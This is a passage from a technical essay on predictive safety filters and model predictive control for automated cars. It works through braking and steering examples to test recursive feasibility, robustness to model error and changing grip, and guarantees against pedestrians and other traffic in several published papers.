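At each step, the filter made the smallest possible change to the current command, as its objective required, but that objective does not include changes needed later. As a result, the car went from accelerating at 2 m/s² to emergency braking with only one step in between. If it had started braking 60 m from the obstacle, a steady deceleration of 1.9 m/s² would have been enough.

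Minimising each correction does not minimise their total either. Yin and colleagues measure intervention as the sum of the squared differences between requested and applied inputs. By that measure, the braking above scores about 1,620. Braking evenly at 5.1 m/s² from the 22 m mark would have scored about 1,480, although the filter would have had to change the first request too.

People in the car may also notice the difference. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025), a study of assisted motor racing, contrasts its own filter with filters that step in at the last moment, whose corrections can feel abrupt.

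A late intervention works only if the brakes respond as fast as the model assumes. Suppose the car's acceleration can change by at most 20 m/s³, so that going from +2 to −6 m/s² takes 0.4 s. A car travelling at 15 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s² then needs 22.75 m to stop instead of 18.75 m. At the 22 m mark, where the filter approved another acceleration, a collision would already have been unavoidable. A filter that included this limit in its model and the current acceleration in its state would have intervened earlier.

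Engineers can also make the filter act earlier by having it plan with weaker braking than the car can deliver. If backup plans may brake at no more than 3 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s has to keep 37.5 m free ahead. The filter then overrides the policy more often, but it brakes more gently and keeps half the braking force in reserve.

After a minimal intervention, the car is on the edge of the feasible set, where a small error can put it outside. If software rounds the second command in the example from −1.1007 to −1.1 m/s², the next stopping distance exceeds the gap by 0.2 mm and the optimisation has no solution.

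Yin and colleagues may have run into this problem. They compare a standard predictive filter with one that keeps the QP form but learns its constraints by reinforcement learning. When they added large errors to the requested inputs, the standard filter's solver reported that no solution existed, while the learned filter had no violations. They blame the standard filter's short horizon and focus on minimal intervention, which they say can gradually drive the system into unrecoverable states.

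This explanation cannot be complete. With an exact model, an invariant terminal set and a feasible start, no sequence of requests can make the filter infeasible, however short its horizon. In the test with a pole balanced on a cart, the standard filter used a linearised model of a nonlinear system, so model error could explain the failure. But the filter also failed on a linear system with two states, which needs no linearisation. There, either the terminal set or the starting state did not meet the theorem's conditions, or the solver missed a solution at the edge of the feasible set.

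### The program that Tatari calls a safety filter

Tatari presents the blend of the previous section as a simplified version of what the paper calls "a true predictive safety filter". The full version is a QP over the planned steering angles δ_0, …, δ_{N−1}:

```
minimise    Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} [ x_iᵀ·Q·x_i + R·δ_i² + R_d·(δ_i − δ_{i−1})² ]  +  μ·(δ_0 − u_L)²

subject to  the linear vehicle model
            |δ_i| ≤ 0.4 rad
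            |δ_i − δ_{i−1}| ≤ 0.15 rad
```

Q, R and R_d weight the tracking error, the steering angle and the change in steering, and μ weights the preference for the learned command. The paper prints the μ term inside the sum, which would count it N times. The form above counts it once, as the paper's surrounding text suggests.

This program has no lane limit and no terminal set. It constrains only the steering. If the last applied angle was within ±0.4 rad, holding it for N steps satisfies both steering limits, so a feasible plan exists in every state, even when the car is 5 m off the road and sliding sideways.

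Tatari writes that the program is designed to provide recursive feasibility and terminal invariance, which the blend lacks. The program is recursively feasible, but only because its constraints are so weak, and this does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. The program has no terminal set, so it cannot provide terminal invariance.

The learned command enters as a soft preference, which the optimiser weighs against tracking and effort. To see the effect, fix the first steering angle at δ and let the optimiser choose the rest. If no limit is active, the lowest remaining cost is a quadratic function of δ, with its minimum at the steering angle that MPC alone would choose:

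```
J(δ) = h·(δ − u_MPC)² + constant
```

The number h is the curvature of the remaining cost in the first input (strictly, half its second derivative). Adding the preference μ·(δ − u_L)² and setting the derivative to zero gives

```
2h·(δ − u_MPC) + 2μ·(δ − u_L) = 0

δ = (1 − α)·u_MPC + α·u_L,      with  α = μ / (h + μ)
```

This is again a blend, and setting λ = μ/h reproduces Tatari's formula α = λ/(1+λ). With a linear model and fixed cost weights, h does not depend on the state, so α is the same in the middle of the lane and at its edge. The only difference is that the MPC command in the printed program comes from a cost without the penalty on the final state that Tatari's MPC includes.

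With Tatari's cost weights, h is at least R + R_d = 1.56, so μ would have to be at least 18.7 to match the blend's α of 12/13. With a matching μ, if the network outputs −0.4 rad and MPC outputs 0.1 rad, the program would steer towards −0.36 rad, as the blend does.

When a steering limit is active, the weights change, but the result still lies between MPC's command and the learned command once both are within the limits. The program does improve on the blend by keeping the applied steering within the rate limit. The tracking cost also has more influence on the steering as the car drifts further from the path, so it may eventually outweigh the learned command. But nothing ensures that this happens before the car leaves the lane.

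### Soft preference and hard certification

A safety filter can treat the learned command as a soft preference without losing its guarantee. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, the command appears only in the objective function, and the guarantee comes from hard constraints on the state and on the end of the plan. The filter uses the objective function only to choose among plans that satisfy these constraints.

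| | Only steering limits | Hard state limits and terminal set as well |
|---|---|---|
| Cost includes tracking and a preference for u_L | a blend, with no lane guarantee (Tatari's printed program) | safe, but also changes safe commands |
| Cost includes only the distance to u_L | the learned command, clipped to the steering limits | safe, and changes only unsafe commands (the predictive safety filter) |

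Adding a lane limit and an invariant terminal set to Tatari's program would move it from the left column to the right column. Under the usual assumptions, it would then keep the car in its lane for every value of μ. A high μ would leave the policy's actions nearly unchanged until a constraint became active, and μ = 0 would give ordinary MPC.

Tatari's results suggest that this would have prevented the three failures. MPC recovered from all 25 starting points, and each recovery is a backup plan. A filter with a lane limit of 1 m, a small invariant set around the centre line and a long enough horizon would therefore have had a feasible plan at every start. The feasibility proof would have applied to all 125 runs, since the simulated car followed the linear model exactly. Whether Tatari's horizon of 0.75 s is long enough depends on the size of the terminal set.

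Tatari announces a companion paper meant to add a terminal invariant set and a nonlinear vehicle model, but searches on 4 December 2026 did not find it.

Some designs lie between soft and hard constraints. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) changes a learned steering command as little as possible, using a separate QP at each of ten predicted steps. Each QP has 14 unknowns, and 12 of them are slack variables for the limits on handling and tyre force, so a solution does not guarantee that the car stays within those limits. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty on the slack variables makes the soft problem return the hard problem's solution whenever one exists. Tatari's preference weight lacks this property because it penalises departures from the learned command, not from the lane.

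### Hard limits without a terminal set

According to *MPC as a Copilot* (2026), predictive safety filters typically include a terminal constraint to guarantee recursive feasibility. Jun and Joa's parking filter has hard limits against collisions but no terminal set, and they state that it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. It still had no collisions in any of its tests.

This result is less surprising given how quickly the simulated car can stop. Its speed matches the speed command after one 0.1 s step, so it can go from its top speed of 3 m/s to a standstill in a single step, a deceleration of 30 m/s². The obstacles do not move, so the car can stop near the end of any collision-free plan and the plan remains valid from then on, which means that standing still serves as a terminal set in this model.

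The braking car cannot escape in this way. Without the terminal set and with a horizon of 1 s (ten steps), its filter still requires that no predicted position lie beyond the obstacle. The car again starts 22 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s, and the filter approves six requests for +2 m/s² in a row. At the seventh step, the car is 12.64 m from the obstacle and travelling at 16.2 m/s, and the optimisation has no solution. The car needs 21.87 m to stop, so even with full braking from that moment, it hits the obstacle at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

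## Model error and changing grip

The filter's guarantee depends on its model matching the vehicle and road, not on whether the learned policy has seen similar states before. If rain halves the tyres' grip, the guarantee no longer applies, however good the policy's commands are.

### A stop that the road does not allow

The braking car at 15 m/s needs 18.75 m to stop at 6 m/s². Suppose the road allows only 3 m/s², which is typical of packed snow. The filter still lets the policy drive on until the gap is 18.75 m and only then brakes fully. When the car reaches the obstacle, its speed is

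```
√(15² − 2·3·18.75) = √112.5 ≈ 10.6 m/s   (38 km/h)
```

As in the earlier damp-road example, the optimisation has no solution one step after full braking begins. By then the car is braking as hard as the road allows, so correcting the model would not change the outcome.

If a car travelling at speed v brakes at the last moment its model allows, and the actual deceleration a_road is lower than the assumed a_model, it hits the obstacle at v·√(1 − a_road/a_model). Because of the square root, even a small braking shortfall leaves a substantial impact speed. At 90% of the assumed braking, the car still hits the obstacle at 32% of its initial speed, or 4.7 m/s in this example.

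The filter could instead plan for braking at 3 m/s² everywhere. It would then need 37.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, and 150 m instead of 75 m to stop from 30 m/s. On a dry road at 15 m/s, it would brake for an obstacle 35 m away although the car could stop in 19 m. The guarantee would hold on every road that allows at least 3 m/s², but fail again on ice that allows only 1 m/s².

Model error also affects steering. Nezami and colleagues warn that wind or a change in surface friction can lead a supervisor to wrong decisions if its model ignores disturbances. But a car can usually correct small steering errors as it drives, so a planner can often allow for them with a modest margin.

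### Constraint tightening

Constraint tightening means planning with stricter limits than the real ones, to leave room for model error and disturbances. To see how much room a plan needs, compare the car's planned and actual lateral positions. A feedback rule adds a correction to the planned steering in proportion to the difference between the two. Suppose this removes a fifth of the error at each step, while wind and model error add up to 0.02 m:

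```
error(next) = 0.8·error + disturbance,     |disturbance| ≤ 0.02 m
```

Starting from zero, the error can reach 0.02 m after one step, 0.036 m after two, 0.049 m after three and 0.067 m after five. It can never exceed 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1 m. The car therefore stays within 0.1 m of the plan, in a band called a tube. If the real limit is 1 m, the planner uses 0.9 m.

The correction also uses some of the available steering angle. If the feedback rule steers by 0.3 rad per metre of error, it may need 0.03 rad to correct a 0.1 m error, so the plan can use only 0.37 of the available 0.4 rad.

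The width of the tube depends heavily on how fast the feedback works. With a factor of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the tube is 0.4 m wide on each side. With no feedback, the factor is 1 and the possible error grows by 0.02 m per step, using up the whole metre after 50 steps.

Emergency braking is close to this last case. A car already braking at full force has none left to correct an error, so the planner has to keep some braking force in reserve.

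A supervisor that checks commands in advance needs a wider tube. The supervisor of Nezami and colleagues predicts the state that a proposed command will lead to, then looks for a plan from there. If it finds none, a second MPC takes over. By the time the backup plan starts, a disturbance has pushed the car away from the predicted state, so the tube has to allow for the disturbances of two steps. In the example, the half-width z must satisfy 0.8·z + 0.02 + 0.8·0.02 ≤ z, so z must be at least 0.18 m instead of 0.1 m.

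This extra caution had a small effect in their simulations. In 13% of the 120 scenarios, the supervisor with tubes intervened one or two time steps (0.1 to 0.2 s) earlier than the one without. Three quarters of these early interventions occurred in the one-third of scenarios with the largest disturbances.

### Robust invariance and the feasibility proof

A set is robustly invariant if the state, once inside it, never leaves under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. The tube has this property because an error of 0.1 m shrinks to 0.08 m before the worst disturbance brings it back to 0.1 m. For the braking car, the states from which it can stop in time at 3 m/s² form a robustly invariant set under full braking on every road that allows at least 3 m/s², since more grip only increases the margin. The set computed for 6 m/s² is not robustly invariant for these roads.

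With this definition, the feasibility proof still works. Let the optimiser start its plan at any state within 0.1 m of the measured one, and let the car apply the planned input plus the feedback correction. At the next step, drop the first input and append one from the terminal controller κ_f, as before. The four checks become:

1. The plan must start near the measured state. The tube is robustly invariant, so the car is within 0.1 m of the state where the shifted plan starts.
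2. The plan must obey the model. The planned states follow the disturbance-free model, so nothing changes here.
3. The plan must satisfy the tightened limits. The old states stayed within 0.9 m, and κ_f respects the tightened limits everywhere in the terminal set.
4. The plan must end in the terminal set S_f, and κ_f keeps the planned state there.

A plan therefore exists at every later step, whatever the disturbances do within their bounds, and the real car stays within 1 m.

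In this version, the command that reaches the car includes a feedback correction. Starting each plan exactly at the measured state is simpler for a filter that should pass the learned command unchanged. Wabersich and Zeilinger do this and tighten the limits a little more at each planned step. In the example, the limits are 1 m now, 0.98 m after one step, 0.964 m after two and so on towards 0.9 m.

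These numbers are just large enough for replanning. If a disturbance pushes the car 0.02 m away from the old plan, a new plan can steer back towards it and reduce the difference to 0.016 m one step later. The old plan's state at that time was within 0.964 m, so the new plan's state is within 0.98 m, exactly the limit for a state one step ahead. The bounds match in the same way at every later step.

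In general form, Wabersich and Zeilinger multiply each limit at step i of the plan by 1 − ε_i, where

```
ε_0 = 0,     ε_{i+1} = ε_i + √(ρ^i)·ε
```

Here ε sets the size of the first tightening, and √ρ corresponds to the factor 0.8. For their simulated pendulum they used ρ = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 20 steps. The tightening then reaches 38% at the end of the plan, which shrinks the terminal set from 30 degrees on either side of hanging to about 18.6. With the same ρ and ε, a horizon of 58 steps would tighten the limits by more than 100%, so no plan would be feasible. A longer horizon can therefore shrink the feasible set when the model is uncertain, which never happens with an exact model and an invariant terminal set.

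Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every choice of ε there is some model error small enough for the tightening to absorb, but their theorem does not provide a convenient value for it. They suggest finding one by running simulations with randomly drawn models and starting states, and lowering the permitted error until no simulation breaks a tightened limit. They also chose the pendulum's tightening by random sampling, so this part of the design relies on tests rather than the proof.

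### What the probability refers to

The filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantees safety with a chosen probability, say 95%. The model has fixed but unknown parameters, and data give a probability distribution over them. The designer picks a set of parameter values that contains the true ones with 95% probability. For each state and input, this set implies a range of possible prediction errors. The filter accepts only plans along which that range stays small enough for the constraint tightening to cover, so the policy can explore new states and inputs only as data reduce the model's uncertainty there.

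The 95% applies to whether the region contains the true parameters, not to each individual command. If it does contain them, the car is guaranteed to satisfy its constraints at all times; otherwise, the theorem provides no guarantee for that car at any time.

A guarantee that covers all steps together is much stronger than one that gives the same probability for each step. If a filter is safe with 99.9% probability at each step and failures are independent, it has only a 30% chance of completing a minute of driving at 20 steps a second without a violation (0.999^1200).

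The number formally depends on the assumption that some choice of parameters makes the model exact. Wabersich and Zeilinger modelled the pendulum's sine gravity term with a degree-five polynomial, which can approximate a sine but never equal it. The assumption therefore fails slightly even in their own test, though the filter performed well.

Assuming fixed parameters causes more trouble for a car, because grip can change from one metre to the next. A single error bound can cover every surface from dry asphalt to snow, but the controller must then plan for 3 m/s² everywhere. A narrower region estimated from dry roads gives a probability that holds only on dry roads.

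### When to trust a neural-network model

The model inside the filter can be a neural network. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called UPSi, built around five small networks that learn the system's dynamics from data. Each network predicts the next state as a mean and a variance. The variance estimates the system's own noise, while disagreement between the five means indicates a lack of data.

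An optimiser that plans with a learned model tends to find its mistakes, because a plan may look safe only where the model is wrong. UPSi therefore restricts its plans to a trusted set. For a single state variable, the test comes down to

```
noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)  ≥  ξ
```

With several state variables, UPSi averages a matrix version of this ratio. The threshold ξ was 0.9 for two of the three test systems, which limits the disagreement variance to 11% of the noise variance. For the third it was 0.7, which raises the limit to 43%.

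Within the trusted set, UPSi computes a tube of ellipsoids, one for each planned step. Each ellipsoid must contain the previous one carried forward by the linearised dynamics, plus the new step's noise and a bound on the linearisation error. In one dimension without linearisation error, this gives the tube from the lane example, where the half-width stays at 0.8·0.1 + 0.02 = 0.1 m.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the system can reach if the networks are unbiased and do not underestimate the noise within the trusted set. They also ran 100,000 simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, and every run stayed in the tube. For this test, they assumed that the noise bound and the constants in the linearisation bound were known.

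Proving that the filter always finds a plan requires more assumptions. One is that after replanning, the new tube fits inside the old one. This follows from the arithmetic in the lane example, but the proof assumes it for ellipsoids whose size depends on the state.

The learning experiments used a simpler version of UPSi on three simulated systems, with eight random seeds each. The baseline is an earlier ensemble-based filter by Gronauer and colleagues (2024), which has no trusted set. Ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest per-seed average.

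| | Pendulum (2 states) | Cart and pole (4 states) | Drone (12 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a solution, earlier filter | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Commands changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Commands changed in evaluation, earlier filter | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Solving time in training, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10–26 s |
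| Solving time in training, earlier filter | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.05 s | 4.7–37 s |
| Probability level of UPSi's tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |

With UPSi, the policies earned about as much reward as without a filter and broke fewer constraints during training than with the earlier filter. The drop in violations was larger for the cart and the drone. UPSi also changed far more commands. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that the changes can be small, so the resulting behavior may still be close to what the policy's original commands would have produced.

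This implementation is too slow for a car. A steering model has four or five states, about as many as the cart and pole, where even the fastest seed averaged 0.27 s per decision. Tatari's controller has to act every 0.05 s.

Frauenknecht and colleagues state that their simplifications break the formal guarantees. The practical filter requires only the planned states to lie in the trusted set, not the whole tube around them. It does not use feedback to keep the tube narrow. Its constraints are soft, with heavily penalised slack variables. If the optimisation keeps failing until the last stored plan runs out, the filter applies the learned command unchecked.

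The practical version's tube is also narrower than the proof's, because it adds variances where the proof adds widths and then cuts off the resulting bell curve at the probability level in the table. At the drone's level of 40%, the state would fall outside the tube more often than inside it, even if the networks estimated the noise perfectly.

Adding variances is reasonable for noise that is independent from one step to the next, because such errors partly cancel. In the lane example it gives a half-width of only 0.033 m:

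```
√(0.8²·0.033² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.033
```

But a wrong tyre model acts as a disturbance in the same direction at every step. A constant disturbance of 0.02 m drives the error towards 0.1 m, three times the width of that tube. The simplification is therefore least suited to the errors that a change in grip produces.

The trusted set does not solve this problem either. The networks receive only the state and the command, so if the state does not include grip, their inputs can be the same on ice as on dry asphalt. If all five networks were trained on dry roads, their predictions will agree just as closely on ice. The predictions may start to differ once the car slides into states that were rare in training, but by then the filter will have approved the commands that led there.

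### Learning a steering offset while driving

A controller can also learn the error while it drives. Bujarbaruah and colleagues consider a car with a constant steering offset, meaning its wheels point slightly away from the commanded direction. Their controller starts with a set of offsets that is sure to contain the true one. After each step, it discards every offset that could not have produced the measured motion, even allowing for the largest possible disturbance.

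For example, suppose the steering offset lies between −2 and 2 degrees and disturbances can shift the measured offset by up to 0.5 degrees. If the car moves as though its wheels were 1.2 degrees off, the true offset must be between 0.7 and 1.7 degrees. If the next measurement gives 0.6 degrees, the offset must also be between 0.1 and 1.1 degrees, which narrows the range to 0.7 to 1.1 degrees.

The plan must satisfy the constraints for every offset in the current set, and the terminal set must be robustly invariant for all of them. Since the set of offsets can only shrink, a plan safe for the larger set is also safe for the smaller one, so the shifted plan remains feasible. The controller recomputes the terminal set at every step, and it can only grow as the set of offsets shrinks. The guarantee applies only while the road's curvature stays the same.

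In a simulation at 30 m/s, this controller satisfied all constraints. A standard robust MPC that allowed for the same disturbances but had a wrong estimate of the offset violated them significantly. The constraints allowed 4 m of lateral deviation on either side, so the test shows that the method handles the offset, but not that it would keep a car in an ordinary lane.

The method depends on the offset staying constant. Suppose the true offset in the example jumps from 0.9 to 1.5 degrees after the set has shrunk to between 0.7 and 1.1. A measurement of 1.8 would imply a range of 1.3 to 2.3, which does not overlap the old set, so the change would be detected. But a measurement of 1.5 would imply a range of 1.0 to 2.0, which overlaps the old set between 1.0 and 1.1. The updated set would then be very small and exclude the true offset, with no sign of a fault.

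Bujarbaruah and colleagues suggest returning to the original set when a change seems likely, or assuming a limit on how fast the offset can change. Either can work for a steering system that wears slowly. They also note that the approach can treat uncertain tyre friction as a bounded disturbance. But a car at 15 m/s can go from asphalt to ice within a single 0.1 s step, so a realistic limit on how fast grip can change would have to allow almost any change between steps.

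### Where the bound comes from

All these guarantees assume a bound on the error, which an engineer has to choose before knowing how large the errors will be. This is a serious objection to robust filters, since a guarantee may be no more reliable than the guessed bound it depends on. A natural reply is that the controller can estimate the bound from data or adapt it while driving.

The reply works for some quantities, such as a steering offset, which affects every metre of driving, so data accumulate quickly and an engineer can start with a very cautious range. But each method still needs a bound that it does not learn. Bujarbaruah and colleagues need the size of the largest disturbance, Wabersich and Zeilinger need a model family that contains the real system, and Frauenknecht and colleagues need a noise bound and limits on how sharply the dynamics can change.

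If this remaining bound is too small, adaptation can make matters worse. In the offset example, suppose the controller assumes disturbances of at most 0.5 degrees, but they can reach 0.8. With a true offset of 0.9 degrees, the car may behave as if the offset were 1.6. The controller then estimates the offset at between 1.1 and 2.1 degrees, which permanently rules out the correct value. A bound that is too large only makes the car drive more cautiously, so an engineer in doubt should choose the larger one.

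Grip is particularly hard to learn from driving. A car that brakes gently at 1 m/s² behaves almost the same on a road that allows 3 m/s² as on one that allows 6 m/s², so the braking shows only that the road allows at least 1 m/s². The car would have to brake at 6 m/s² to justify planning for it, and few passengers would accept that as a routine test.

Even a perfect grip measurement covers only the road under the tyres, but the backup plan depends on the road ahead. Cameras, weather data or messages from other cars could help, but only if the information arrives in time. At 15 m/s, a warning that the road allows only 3 m/s² of deceleration has to reach the braking car before the gap falls below 37.5 m, or the filter has no feasible plan.

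Other designs relax the premise differently, for example with backup plans that hold for a whole family of noise distributions, or with safe sets that depend on the road surface. Engineers must still specify which distributions or surfaces to allow for. Without a reliable forecast of grip, they could plan for the worst surface the car is likely to meet and accept slower driving everywhere else. Or they could state the lowest grip for which the guarantee holds and keep the car off roads with less.

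## Other road users and moving constraints

Other road users determine where the car has to stop, and that can change between two time steps. Suppose the car is driving at 15 m/s towards a crossing 15 m ahead, where a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The controller forecasts that the pedestrian will stay there, so it plans to drive over the crossing, and the plan satisfies every constraint. One step (0.05 s) later, the pedestrian walks into the road. The car is now 14.25 m from the crossing and needs 18.75 m to stop with the available grip. No feasible plan exists, and even with full braking the car reaches the crossing at 7.3 m/s (26 km/h).

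The standard proof of recursive feasibility fails when the constraints change between time steps, even if the model is exact and the car applies the planned input unchanged. The shifted plan satisfies the constraints forecast at time k, but the optimisation at time k+1 enforces new ones.

A tube around the car's planned trajectory does not solve the problem of uncertain pedestrian motion. In *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020) point out that robust MPC normally deals with disturbances to the controlled system, and feedback can keep their effects within a fixed band. The car cannot control a pedestrian this way, so the region the pedestrian might occupy grows the further ahead the controller looks.

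### Consistent forecasts and a safe set

Batkovic and colleagues repair the proof with two conditions. One of them concerns the forecasts. Let g_{n|k} be the collision constraint for time step n as forecast at time k. The condition is

```
g_{n|k+1}(x, u) ≤ g_{n|k}(x, u)     for every planned state and input
```

A position is allowed when g ≤ 0, so a later forecast may add to the positions allowed by an earlier one but must not remove any.

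A controller can meet this condition by forecasting every position that a road user could reach. Suppose a pedestrian walks at between 1 and 2 m/s. The forecast for 2 s ahead covers 2 to 4 m along the pedestrian's path. If the pedestrian has covered 1.8 m after the first second, the new forecast for the same moment runs from 2.8 to 3.8 m, which lies inside the old one. This holds as long as the pedestrian stays within the assumed speeds. If the pedestrian runs at 3 m/s, the new forecast is 4 to 5 m and the condition fails. It also fails for a forecast that only extends the current motion, as in the example at the kerb.

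Batkovic and colleagues state this as a lemma for any forecast that contains all reachable positions, but strictly that condition is not quite sufficient. The new region can extend beyond the old one if the controller rounds it up by more than it did at the previous step, or if the region starts from a noisy measurement. A simple remedy is to keep only the overlap of the two forecasts, which contains the pedestrian's true position if both forecasts do.

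The other condition concerns the end of the plan, because after enough time the reachable region covers the whole road, including any place where the car could wait. Batkovic and colleagues therefore assume a safe set of states in which the car can remain and the collision constraints always count as satisfied. Their main example is a car parked in a suitable place, such as a parking bay or an emergency lane. The forecast must then rule out pedestrians walking into the parked car, even though they physically could.

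The optimisation evaluates its objective over a horizon of N steps but enforces the constraints over a horizon of M steps, where M is at least N. The plan must reach the safe set by step M. The extra steps let the car still be moving at step N, as long as it can reach safety from there.

The remaining assumptions are standard. The model is continuous, the cost is zero on the reference path and increases with distance from it, and the reference obeys the model and the constraints known in advance. An ordinary terminal set must also exist for those constraints. Unlike in the standard theory, the reference does not have to avoid other road users.

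The theorem states that if all these assumptions hold and the first optimisation has a solution, the car satisfies its constraints at all times. The proof again drops the first input of the old plan and appends one at the end:

1. For the steps kept from the old plan, g_{n|k+1} ≤ g_{n|k} ≤ 0, so they satisfy the new collision constraints.
2. The appended input keeps the car in the safe set, where the collision constraints hold by assumption.

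The cost again plays no part in the argument, so a predictive safety filter with these constraints would have the same guarantee.

### Driving within the visible road

The consistency condition also covers road users whom the car cannot yet see. If a pedestrian appears from behind a wall, the constraints become stricter. Batkovic and colleagues require the plan to stay within sensor range and the forecast to assume that someone could appear at any time at the edge of that range or from behind an obstacle.

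Suppose the car has 15 m of clear view and can brake at 6 m/s². It can stop within that distance only if

```
v ≤ √(2·6·15) = √180 ≈ 13.4 m/s   (48 km/h)
```

A car travelling at 15 m/s with a clear view of 15 m would still be moving at 6.7 m/s when it reached the edge of that view, even if it braked immediately. A delay of 0.3 s before the brakes act lowers the maximum speed from which it can stop within view to 11.7 m/s. Without that delay, the limit is 9.5 m/s if the road allows braking at only 3 m/s². It is also 9.5 m/s on a narrow road where an oncoming car may appear at the same speed, because both cars must stop within the same 15 m.

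As the car moves forward, its view of the road usually extends further. Each newly visible stretch that turns out to be empty removes an assumed obstacle, so the constraints only relax. If a lorry blocks the view again, the controller should still use its earlier observations, because a stretch that was empty a moment ago can fill up only as fast as other road users can move into it.

Braking comfort also affects the speed limit. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses emergency plans that brake at 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution. With 15 m of view, this allows a speed of 11.0 m/s. Gentler plans are more comfortable when the car has to follow them, but they take longer to stop the car, so the forecast must extend further ahead and the car drives too cautiously more often.

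### The simulations and the Volvo test

In *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments*, Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to city driving. Their pedestrian model assumes people follow a network of pavements and crossings at a roughly known speed. Uncertainty along the path grows with time, but uncertainty across it stays bounded because the model assumes people steer back towards the path. Batkovic and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat strict". It excludes a pedestrian who crosses the road at an arbitrary point.

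For each pedestrian and each future step, the controller computes the stretch of the car's path that the car must avoid. The car must either stay before this stretch (yield) or be beyond it (pass). The published formula swaps the two ends of the stretch, which would allow the car to be inside it. Since the choice between yielding and passing makes the problem nonconvex, the controller solves a separate optimisation for each combination of choices and applies the solution with the lowest cost. To limit the number of combinations, it considers both options only at the nearest crossing and always plans to yield at later ones.

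In simulation, a car approached a crossing where a wall hid a pedestrian. The horizon was 5 s, of which the first 1 s counted towards the cost, and the car could brake at 5 m/s². A controller that ignored hidden pedestrians detected this one about 1.5 s into the run, braked fully and still hit them. The optimiser kept returning plans after the detection only because a slack variable had softened the collision constraint. When the controller assumed that a pedestrian might be behind the wall, the car slowed down early and let the pedestrian cross. In a run with no pedestrian, the car slowed down in the same way but continued without stopping once the controller could detect that the crossing was clear.

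For the vehicle test, Batkovic and colleagues used a Volvo XC90 on a closed track. The car turned left at a four-way junction with a pedestrian crossing before and after the turn. The team simulated all pedestrians because the car had no working camera software. The controller replanned every 50 ms with a horizon of 5 s, and this time the cost function covered the first 3.25 s. A laptop solved up to three optimisations in parallel, and none took more than 40 ms. The team added the steering interface's 150 ms delay to the model.

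The car began to slow down after about 6 s, stopped for the first pedestrian and set off again after 15 s. At the second crossing, it slowed down until it could guarantee getting across before the next pedestrian arrived, then accelerated. The test shows that the optimisation can run in real time on a full-size car with imperfect positioning and delayed steering. The guarantee also depends on real pedestrians staying within the forecast regions, which this test cannot establish.

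### An optimistic plan with a fail-safe backup

The controller of Batkovic and colleagues uses the same cautious forecast for driving and for safety. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, 2020) separates the two. A stochastic MPC, which allows a small probability of breaking a constraint, drives the car. It forecasts the most likely motion of each surrounding car and adds a margin that depends on the accepted risk.

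Before the car applies the first input of this optimistic plan, a second optimisation starts from the state to which that input would lead. It searches for a fail-safe plan that avoids every position the other cars could reach. There are three possible outcomes:

- If a fail-safe plan exists, the car applies the optimistic input and stores the fail-safe plan.
- If the stochastic MPC has no solution, the second optimisation starts from the current state instead. The car applies the first input of the resulting fail-safe plan and stores the rest.
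- If the search for a fail-safe plan fails, the car applies the next input from the plan it stored earlier.

Every stored plan ends with full braking to a standstill. Brüdigam and colleagues call the scheme recursively feasible, but in a weaker sense than in the earlier sections, because the optimisation may fail and leave the car with only its stored plan to keep it safe. Successive forecasts do not have to be consistent, but each one must contain what the other cars actually do. The stored plan then remains free of collisions even if a later forecast is more pessimistic.

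The proof also holds regardless of how the optimistic input was chosen, so a learned policy could replace the stochastic MPC. However, the scheme would reject an unsafe command instead of searching for the nearest safe one.

The guarantee requires an exact model of the controlled car, a safe plan at the start and forecasts that cover everything the other cars can do. It also assumes that the controlled car can brake at least as hard as the other cars and that those cars obey the traffic rules built into the forecasts. In the simulations, other cars could not reverse, leave the road or hit the car directly ahead of them. Each could change lanes only once within the 2 s horizon, and only if it was fast enough and the gap was large enough.

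These rules matter because physical limits alone leave very large regions where a car could be. With the paper's limits of 9 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s² for accelerating, a car travelling at 20 m/s could be 15.5 to 22.5 m further along after 1 s and 22 to 50 m after 2 s, excluding the length of the car.

The fail-safe plan must end with the car pointing along its lane, at least 22.5 m behind the car ahead and slow enough to stop behind it if both brake fully. If the car ahead is stationary, the final speed can be at most 20.1 m/s. The plan does not have to end at a standstill, because the car could not stop from motorway speed within 2 s.

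Brüdigam and colleagues simulated a three-lane motorway with five other cars. In ordinary traffic, the combined controller overtook slower cars and kept its speed close to the desired 27 m/s. Used by itself, the fail-safe planner stayed behind slower cars, so its total driving penalty was about 3,600 times as high.

In an emergency scenario, one car braked to a standstill and another swerved into the middle lane. The stochastic MPC collided when used on its own, but the combined controller abandoned its lane change, returned to the right-hand lane and overtook later. The combined controller also had no collisions in a further 1,000 runs with random starting positions. However, the other cars in those runs kept a constant speed and stayed in their lanes, so the runs hardly tested the worst case.

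The scheme resembles contingency MPC, which optimises an expected plan and a worst-case plan that share their first input. Batkovic and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that sharing the first input does not by itself guarantee recursive feasibility in traffic.

### How fail-safe trajectories are checked online

Brüdigam and colleagues build on work by Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and others on fail-safe trajectories, emergency manoeuvres that remain safe whatever other road users legally do. The basic test appears in Althoff and Dolan (2014), *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. A manoeuvre passes if the area the automated car occupies never overlaps the area that other road users could occupy at the same time. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

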